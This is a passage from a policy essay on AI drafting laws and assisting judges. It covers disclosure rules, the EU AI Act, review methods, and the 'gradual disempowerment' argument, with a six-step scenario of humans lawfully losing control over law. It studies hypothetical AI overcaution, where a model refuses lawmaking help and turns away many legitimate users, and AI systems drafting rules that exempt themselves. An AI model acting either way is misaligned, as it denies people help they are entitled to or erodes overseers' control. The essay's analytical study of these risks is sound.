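Parliaments have mostly chosen disclosure. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 guidelines, which Suvanto and colleagues quote, advise parliaments to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used". If a supplier admitted that one version of its model handled tax exemptions badly, a parliament could use the labels to find every labelled document that version had helped to write. But the labels wouldn't show which clauses came from the model. The guidelines are only advice, and the search of British and Swedish parliamentary texts found no disclosures.

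The European Parliament is considering firmer rules. Its officials are worried by a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist. Stanciuc reports that one member got wrong legal advice from an AI tool, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove it.

Against this background, Roberta Metsola warned on 4 November that drafting with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). Debate does protect real authority to some extent, because a member who has to explain to an opponent why her amendment says "workers" will soon find out whether she knows the reason.

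The planned rules rest on three principles: members and staff should be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools, and check all work before it goes out. The second protects confidential information and has little to do with whether humans or AI make the decisions. The duty to check could matter a great deal, but a quick look for invented citations might satisfy it.

Since 2024 the Parliament's staff have had to label work they did with AI. Members, who hold the formal authority, don't have to, even for amendments. Extending the requirement to members may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure, according to Kitson, and its constitutional affairs committee would have to consider the change first.

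The Parliament is also building its own platform, which will offer models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral (Stanciuc 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*). A parliament that runs its own platform could record which amendments began there, but it has no such record for a member who uses ChatGPT on her own phone.

On 12 November the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026)). The members agreed that AI must never replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. This principle protects only formal authority, because a member who votes for an amendment she hasn't read still bears political responsibility for it, and her vote isn't automated. The resolution is also not binding.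 It proposes an "AI observatory" to study how AI affects democratic processes and the balance between EU institutions (EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026)). The observatory could measure members' real authority, for instance by counting how often they change AI drafts, but the proposal gives it no extra money.

Italy's Chamber of Deputies has drafted 33 pages of guidelines on AI use, which were due for final adoption in September. Deputies would have to disclose AI use that significantly affected material meant for people outside the Chamber, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*. A deputy who considered an AI's choice between "employees" and "workers" a matter of style would not disclose it.

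The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) reports that Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament, used AI to help write proposed rules for his party's members there. The rules would restrict the use of AI for deciding how to vote and for writing speeches, but allow it to help with amendments and to generate policy options. The restriction on voting decisions is valuable because it protects members' authority over their votes. The rest is harder to justify. The rules restrict AI more for speeches than for amendments, though only amendments can change the law, and a member who chooses for herself among a chatbot's policy options has still let it set her agenda.

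### Courts under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI more strictly in courts than in parliaments. Its AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Suppliers must document and test these systems, keep logs, and design them so that a person can oversee and override them. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

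According to the European bar council CCBE (2025), a system is not classed as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the outcome and meets one of four conditions. It must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human's assessment, or prepare for an assessment.

The European Commission issued draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026, and its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts. A system is high-risk if it drafts judgments, even for small claims, or if it reads a delivery company's case and picks out the precedents that apply. A keyword search for rulings on "workers" is not high-risk. A public case-law database is exempt even if AI summarises the rulings, because the Commission regards this as a narrow procedural task.

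That exemption may be too broad. A summary can change what later judges take the law to be without applying it to anybody's case, as with the invented one-in-ten test. The draft also exempts tools that build a timeline from the evidence, provided they don't analyse it, although choosing which events belong in a timeline involves some judgement.

Another, more helpful exemption covers tools that compare a judge's finished draft with the case file and list facts she hasn't addressed. These tools aren't high-risk as long as they don't suggest the answers. This gives suppliers a reason to build tools that judges use after deciding. Such a tool could alert the judge that she had overlooked how often the couriers send substitutes, with less risk of swaying her towards one side.

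The Act's introductory text also says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. Introductory text guides courts in reading a law but creates no duties by itself. The duty to design systems for human oversight is binding and covers the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it can't ensure that a busy judge uses the oversight controls.

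The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers courts and elections but not the drafting of laws. From December 2027, high-risk systems will include one that writes a court ruling on a single unpaid debt, but not one that writes the statute on unpaid debts. There is some justification for this difference, because parliaments debate in public and can correct their mistakes, but a bad clause in a statute can affect far more people than a bad ruling.

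Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023 and updated since, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. It accepts AI for summarising text, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that a judge can't verify. A judge who signed an AI draft without reading it would be ignoring this advice, but the losing side would probably never find out, because judges don't generally have to describe how they prepared a ruling.

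Colombia's Constitutional Court held in judgment T-323 of 2024 that AI cannot replace a judge's own reasoning. The Court was reviewing a January 2023 ruling by a judge in Cartagena that a health insurer couldn't charge for an autistic child's treatment. The judge had included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in the ruling. The Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It also told the country's judicial council to issue guidelines.

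Whether a judge decided before consulting ChatGPT is a sensible test, but he could consult it first and then write the ruling as if he had decided first. A dated note of his decision, made before he consulted ChatGPT, would be better evidence.

### Why a signature proves so little

Both American judges whose staff used AI to prepare faulty orders had signed those orders. A judge can sign a draft after only glancing at it, so anyone who checks compliance by looking for signatures will miss such cases.

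Honest reviewers also start signing too quickly. If an AI system makes a serious mistake in 2% of its drafts, about 36% of judges (0.98⁵⁰) would see no serious mistakes in their first 50 drafts, even if they read every word. They might reasonably start reading faster, although the next draft is as likely to be wrong as the first was. Colleagues can see a slow reviewer's backlog but not the mistakes a fast reviewer misses.

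Legislators have the same problem with long bills. California's constitution already requires a bill to be public for 72 hours before the final vote, except in emergencies. Someone reading around the clock would have more than seven hours for each clause of a ten-clause bill, but only about four minutes for each clause of a 1,000-clause bill. A waiting period that grew with the length of the bill would protect readers better and give sponsors a reason to keep AI drafts short.

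### Making the review real

More time helps only if reviewers use it well, for example by checking some clauses thoroughly instead of skimming them all. Suppose a 200-clause bill contains ten clauses that the sponsor would have rejected if she had understood them. If lawyers study 40 clauses chosen at random, and recognise a bad one when they see it, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Finding one should be enough to send the whole draft back. But if somebody has planted a single loophole, the same sample has only a 20% chance of including it. The lawyers should therefore read every definition, exception and penalty, and sample the rest.

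A legislature could test its reviewers too. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. Parliamentary lawyers could plant a few bad clauses in AI drafts before review, then remove any that reviewers missed. If reviewers caught only three out of ten, the legislature would know that their approval meant little. The lawyers would need a reliable list of the planted clauses, because forgetting to remove one would be worse than not testing at all.

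Reviewers also have to know how to draft, because someone who has never written an exemption may not think of the alternatives that an AI draft left out. A drafting office could have humans alone write one bill in ten, which would preserve the skill, provide human drafts to compare with the AI system's, and keep the legislature able to stop using the system.

A second AI system's approval is weak evidence that the first one's draft is sound, because rival models share many errors. It is more useful to have both systems draft the bill separately from the same instructions and list every difference. If one wrote "employees" and the other "workers", the sponsor would learn that there was a choice to make. This comparison would miss choices on which the models agreed, so it would still be worth asking one to argue for the couriers and the other for the regulator.

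Published prompts would let outsiders do some of this work. If the sponsor asked only for an exemption for small companies, anyone could see that the threshold of 50 did not come from her prompt, and a journalist could ask why she had kept it. However, prompts can contain confidential advice, and a long exchange may be harder to follow than the bill. Outsiders also could not always reproduce the result, because the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model. Publishing the final instructions and the first unedited draft might be enough, since readers could compare the draft with the enacted text to see how much people had changed.

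### The case for lighter rules

Thorough review uses up much of the time that AI saves. If a bill takes 40 hours to draft by hand, a department that has AI draft it in one hour and then spends 20 hours reviewing it saves 19 hours. A department that only required a signature would save 39. Officials under pressure will notice that difference every week, but a bad clause may not cause trouble for years.

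Strict rules would also hurt the legislators with the least help. A Vermont legislator with no paid staff can't have lawyers study 40 clauses of her bill, and without a chatbot she may go back to accepting text from a lobbyist, who may have written it with Claude. Legislators seldom have to disclose that a lobbyist drafted their bill, so a disclosure rule that covered only AI would burden legislators who try to work independently more than those who accept a lobbyist's draft. This is a good reason to extend disclosure to lobbyists' drafts, and a weaker reason to drop the AI rule.

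Disclosing AI use can also hurt politicians. Suvanto and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of British respondents didn't support members of parliament using AI assistants, and South Korea's president suffered politically for being open about using Gemini. If voters punish politicians who admit to using AI, those who label their use voluntarily will mostly be the honest ones. Requiring everyone to disclose would be fairer, but only if a penalty for hiding AI use were likely enough to deter people.

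Court delays also harm people. A rule that made a Pakistani judge write every routine order unaided would protect her authority but prolong the wait for people who have already waited years. She could reasonably let an AI system draft an adjournment order, and do the reasoning herself when someone might lose a home or go to prison. The Italian guidelines would similarly match the amount of human oversight to the nature and effects of the text.

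A legislature could apply the same idea to statutes and regulations. It might accept a light review for a rule on the format of forms, but require a full review for taxes, criminal penalties, elections and the rules on AI itself. For urgent bills, it could allow a quick review on condition that the law expired after two years unless members voted to renew it. The renewal vote would add little protection if members asked the same AI system whether the law had worked.

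## Whether lawful steps could add up to a loss of human control

Each channel through which AI systems influence the law looks manageable on its own. A legislator can reject a draft, and an appeal court can correct a ruling. The combined effects might be harder to manage if they accumulated over many years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of sensible decisions to let AI do the work, even if no AI system seized power. Kolt calls the legal version of this "legal disempowerment".

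For lawmaking, the argument runs as follows:

1. A law-following AI system, which refuses to act illegally, obeys whatever law is in force.
2. The law in force lets AI systems draft bills, advise legislators, help lobbyists and assist judges.
3. As people check this work less, real authority over the law moves to the AI systems.
4. Competition and workload lead people to check less.
5. Laws made this way can widen the role of AI systems and make it harder to reverse.
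6. Humans could therefore lose control over the law without anybody taking an illegal step.

The claim about what law-following AI does rests on a definition, and the claim about what current law allows can be checked against the law itself. The claims about falling checks, shifting authority and difficult reversal are at least partly forecasts. Someone who thought each of these three 70% likely, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all three at about 34%. The conclusion is only that humans could lose control, so it can be right even if that outcome is unlikely.

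### Would courts and constitutions hold?

A constitution is also law in force, so an AI system that follows the law should refuse to help a president cancel an election. Such refusals are strong protection against a sudden seizure of power.

Requiring AI systems to follow the law is much weaker protection against gradual change. Constitutions generally specify who must pass a law but not who may write it, so a parliament that approves AI drafts unread has usually complied with its constitution. A constitution's meaning also depends on judges. When a court issues a surprising ruling, some human officials comply at once while others wait for an appeal. *Law-Following AI* raises the possibility that a single district judge could change how every law-following system interprets the law. The article suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

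Strict obedience by AI systems could also keep bad laws in place. In 1961 Estelle Griswold opened a birth control clinic in Connecticut, where contraception was illegal, and police arrested her. Her appeal led the US Supreme Court to strike down the ban in 1965. A strictly law-following AI system would have refused to help run the clinic. *Law-Following AI* accepts that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, but leaves open how capable of disobedience an AI system should be. Kolt adds that if AI agents enforced every rule perfectly, people might face punishment before they could get a challenge heard.

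### AI systems that write their own rules

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described early internet regulation as "law taming code". Kolt points out that this becomes circular when AI systems write both the code and the law. An AI system that helped draft the rules on AI would then follow those rules, and its developers could truthfully say that it obeyed the law.

Suppose a parliament wants humans to review any AI system that decides who gets welfare payments, and it uses another AI system to draft the law. The draft applies the duty to systems that "make" decisions, rather than systems that "make or recommend" them. Most welfare systems only recommend a decision, which an official then approves, so the narrower wording exempts them. The narrower wording need not be deliberate. It could result from training text that contains more submissions from technology companies than from welfare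 claimants.

Kolt and colleagues identify three problems with this kind of lawmaking. People may no longer take part in making the rules or deciding on them. The AI system may not give the public explanation that people expect of lawmakers. And those subject to the law may in effect write it, without any authority to do so. Industries have long done something similar through regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the agency that is supposed to regulate them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman also found that American courts came to accept companies' own anti-discrimination procedures as evidence that the companies obeyed the law.

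The welfare rule would still look like good law. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes "thin" legality, in which rules are public, stable and consistently applied, from "thick" legality, in which rules have a recognised author and acceptable reasons. The exemption would have thin legality, but nobody could give a reason for it, because no human had chosen it.

No AI system is known to have shaped an enacted law on AI in its own favour. The closest documented example is Claude's work on Anthropic's constitution, which is not law.

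### Who gains when people check less

If legislators stop reading drafts, control may pass to the company that trains the drafting system, and so to its human owners. On this view, people lose power to other people, a serious but familiar problem that governments could address with competition law or a publicly owned model. Present evidence, such as Park's experiment on developers' training, mostly supports this view, and a supplier can still retrain or withdraw a model.

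Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may not keep control either, because AI systems could work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. If a supplier's system drafted 5,000 clauses a day for forty governments, neither the supplier nor the ministers could read them all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control is not a fixed quantity, so several parties can lose it at once. For example, voters could lose control over their government while the government lost control over its own AI systems.

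Kulveit and colleagues also mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning most of the wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power, but since the entrepreneurs were human, it doesn't show that humanity as a whole can lose power. A supplier can also influence thousands of clauses without reading them if it changes the model that writes them and can predict the effect.

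Rival systems might expose each other's faults. If one company's model inserted a definition that favoured the company, a competitor's model could find it, and the competitor would have a motive to publicise it. This protects well against a single selfish supplier, but much less against the many errors that rival models share. Rival suppliers also have some interests in common. Although each would readily report the other's errors in a tax bill, both would lose business if parliament hired more human drafters.

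### Pressure to check less and reasons to resist

Nobody seems to have measured how often legislators check AI drafts, so the best figures come from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of these requests and start 25% of interactive sessions with the permission checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

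A low rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands may be harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do examine the larger choices. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Legislators might similarly argue over a bill's principles and let most of its clauses through. That would be riskier in law than in programming, because a faulty program often fails soon after someone runs it, while a clause that says "workers" instead of "employees" may cause no visible trouble for years.

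Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce checking further. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to those that don't, and states that rely on human officials may lose influence to states that give AI more power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which concerns a future with far more capable AI, forecasts that institutions would then treat human deliberation as an expense and delegate more, until people lost the ability to object.

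This pressure is probably stronger on regulations than on statutes, because bargaining delays statutes more than drafting does. A government that updates its financial rules in a week may attract banks from one that takes a year.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that forecasts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may be better at organising than earlier workers, because many are highly skilled. There are also signs of political resistance, including the backlash against South Korea's president for consulting Gemini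 and the American bans on AI personhood.

But people are most likely to resist changes they can see. They might protest if they lose a job to AI, but probably not over a definition in a regulation. Jedlička also grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Kulveit and colleagues give a further reason to expect resistance to weaken. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and cooperation. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If a government got most of its revenue from AI companies, a general strike would put less pressure on it.

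Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in very different ways, so they are unlikely to lose control at the same time or in the same way, and the others could learn from one country's bad experience. This makes a permanent, worldwide loss of control less likely, though it would do little for people in the first country that lost control.

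### Could people repeal what they had passed?

The most important objection to the idea that lawful steps could add up to a loss of human control is that humans would still have the vote, and a legislature can repeal an ordinary law by majority. People haven't permanently lost power that they can take back whenever they like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly holds that dependence on AI, or a temporary delegation to it, is not permanent disempowerment.

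Repeal takes time, however. If an AI system wrote 2,000 regulations a year and parliament could examine and repeal only 50, parliament could undo 2.5% of each year's output. It could abolish all the regulations in a single act, but people would need new ones immediately, and the quickest source would be the same AI system.

Legislators would also have to know what to repeal. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might produce law that suits machines and that citizens can't follow without AI help. Kolt adds that the rules might change faster than people could learn them. If legislators asked an AI system which regulations to repeal, they would be relying on it for the decision meant to restore their control.

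Skills may disappear before AI replaces the people who have them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that they think AI will soon do. If law students hear that drafting jobs are about to vanish, they will specialise in something else, and ten years later parliament may be unable to find human drafters, even if the prediction was wrong.

Jedlička makes a compatible point about lock-in, which happens when a choice, even one that wasn't the best option, becomes hard to reverse because people have organised their work and spending around it. Britain settled a dispute between rival track widths by an act of Parliament in 1846, and changing the standard later would have meant rebuilding track and trains. If thousands of companies built their software around AI-written rules, they would have a similar reason to oppose repeal.

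No legislature is known to have tried and failed to take lawmaking back from an AI system. The claim that reversal would be difficult is therefore the most speculative part of the argument, although the conclusion depends on it.

### Six legal steps

Suppose a country has a parliament of 100 members and 30 human drafters, each paid $100,000 a year. Its constitution lets parliament entrench a law with 67 votes, after which repealing the law also takes 67 votes. Parliament has passed the law on reporting data thefts. The country then takes these steps, all legal there.

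| Step | Who could stop it | Cost of stopping it then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parliament buys an AI drafting system, and its drafters review every clause. | A majority of members | Slower drafting |
| 2. After two years with few mistakes, parliament cuts the drafters from 30 to six. | A majority of members | $2.4 million a year in salaries |
| 3. An act lets the data regulator revise its rules every week with the same system, if a minister signs each revision. | A majority of members, or a minister who won't sign | Rules that lag behind new kinds of theft |
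| 4. An appeal court, relying on a memo from the same base model, holds that judges should accept these rules unless they are absurd. | A higher court, or parliament by a new act | Longer trials, or time for another bill |
| 5. An act makes companies install software that applies the rules automatically, and the regulator stops publishing a version for human readers. | A majority of members, or possibly a court | Slower compliance and more mistakes by companies |
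| 6. Companies ask for certainty, and parliament entrenches the arrangement. | Any 34 members | Companies delay some investment |

A law-following AI system could help with all six steps. Each step also has an ordinary justification, such as saving money or keeping up with thieves, so people could approve it without being foolish or corrupt.

Undoing the steps is much harder than preventing them. If 100,000 companies each spend $20,000 on the software in step 5, abandoning it would waste $2 billion, enough to have paid the 24 dismissed drafters for more than 800 years. After step 6, repeal would fail even if 66 of the 100 members supported it.

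A court might still stop the process at step 5, since many legal systems expect people to be able to read the rules they must obey. Even after step 6, the country would not have lost control over law as a whole. Humans could still decide its taxes and criminal penalties, and voters could elect 67 members who favoured repeal. A general loss of control would require a similar process in many areas of law.

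Parts of the chain resemble real events. Legislative staff already draft with AI, and the United Arab Emirates plans to have an AI system propose continual revisions to its laws. The US Department of Transportation lost many of its lawyers around the time it was planning to draft rules with Gemini, though there is no sign that AI caused the departures. No country is known to have taken anything like the last two steps.

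### Could an AI system stay out of lawmaking?

One response Kolt and colleagues consider is to limit the role of AI systems in lawmaking, so that humans make the consequential decisions and can intervene. A developer could impose this limit by training a model to refuse to write bills, regulations, judgments and letters to legislators. A legislature could also require the limit by statute, which law-following AI systems would obey only until the legislature repealed it.

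A complete refusal would inconvenience many people who aren't making law. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns real lawmaking, and a model refuses 95% of those but also refuses 1% of all other requests by mistake. Out of 100,000 requests, it would turn away 95 from people making law and 999 from everyone else, such as students writing a mock bill or tenants asking what a new act means.

Restricting AI help with lawmaking would most hurt the lawmakers and others involved who have the least other help, such as Vermont's legislators. A bank could hire lawyers or find a model without the restriction. Kulveit and colleagues expect more such evasion when a restriction sacrifices more value, and they think limits on AI will mostly serve as stopgaps. A developer that decided by itself to refuse requests for help with lawmaking would also gain power, because it would be choosing who got that help.

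A narrower design would burden users less. The AI system could help with drafting but would contact an official only after a person had approved the message. When a clause settled a question of policy, the system would offer at least two versions and explain the difference. The sponsor of the data-theft bill would then have to choose between "employees" and "workers", which might take her ten minutes. For rules about AI itself, the system could answer questions and find errors but would leave the wording to humans. Those rules would take longer to write, but they are a small part of the law.

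This design would leave the AI system some influence, because the system might not recognise that "workers" involved a policy choice, and it would still decide which two versions to offer. Rules about AI are also hard to separate from other law, because a tax on electricity or a change to copyright can affect AI companies more than a law with "artificial intelligence" in its title. The design would mainly help with choices that a sponsor would have made herself if she had noticed them.

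### How the channels compare

The channels differ in how much warning they give. Legislators would have to vote publicly to let digital minds vote, so opponents would have time to organise, but an adviser's influence can grow without any vote. The last column of the table applies only if somebody has already noticed the change.

| Channel | Legal today? | Authority that could move | Visibility | Ease of reversal |
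|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting bills | Generally yes | Real | Low without disclosure | Easy while skilled human drafters remain |
| Drafting regulations | Generally yes, though agencies may have to explain their rules | Real | Low | Harder, because there is more text and less debate |
| Advising on proposals and votes | Yes | Real, including agenda-setting | Very low | Easy for one legislator, harder if a whole chamber relies on one supplier |
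| Lobbying | Yes, but often not under a false identity | Real, mostly over which proposals get attention | Partial, because disclosure laws cover human lobbyists | Moderate, because free speech rights limit bans |
| Assisting judges | Mostly, with stricter EU duties from December 2027 | Real | Low, because parties may never find out | Moderate, through appeals |
| Shaping precedent | Yes | Real | Very low | Hard once a high court has adopted a rule |
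| Running companies | Unclear without humans, but possible through a human director | Real, through lawsuits and political spending | Moderate, because companies must register | Hard once the companies have property and lawyers |
| Voting as digital minds | No | Formal | High | Very hard once digital voters are a majority |
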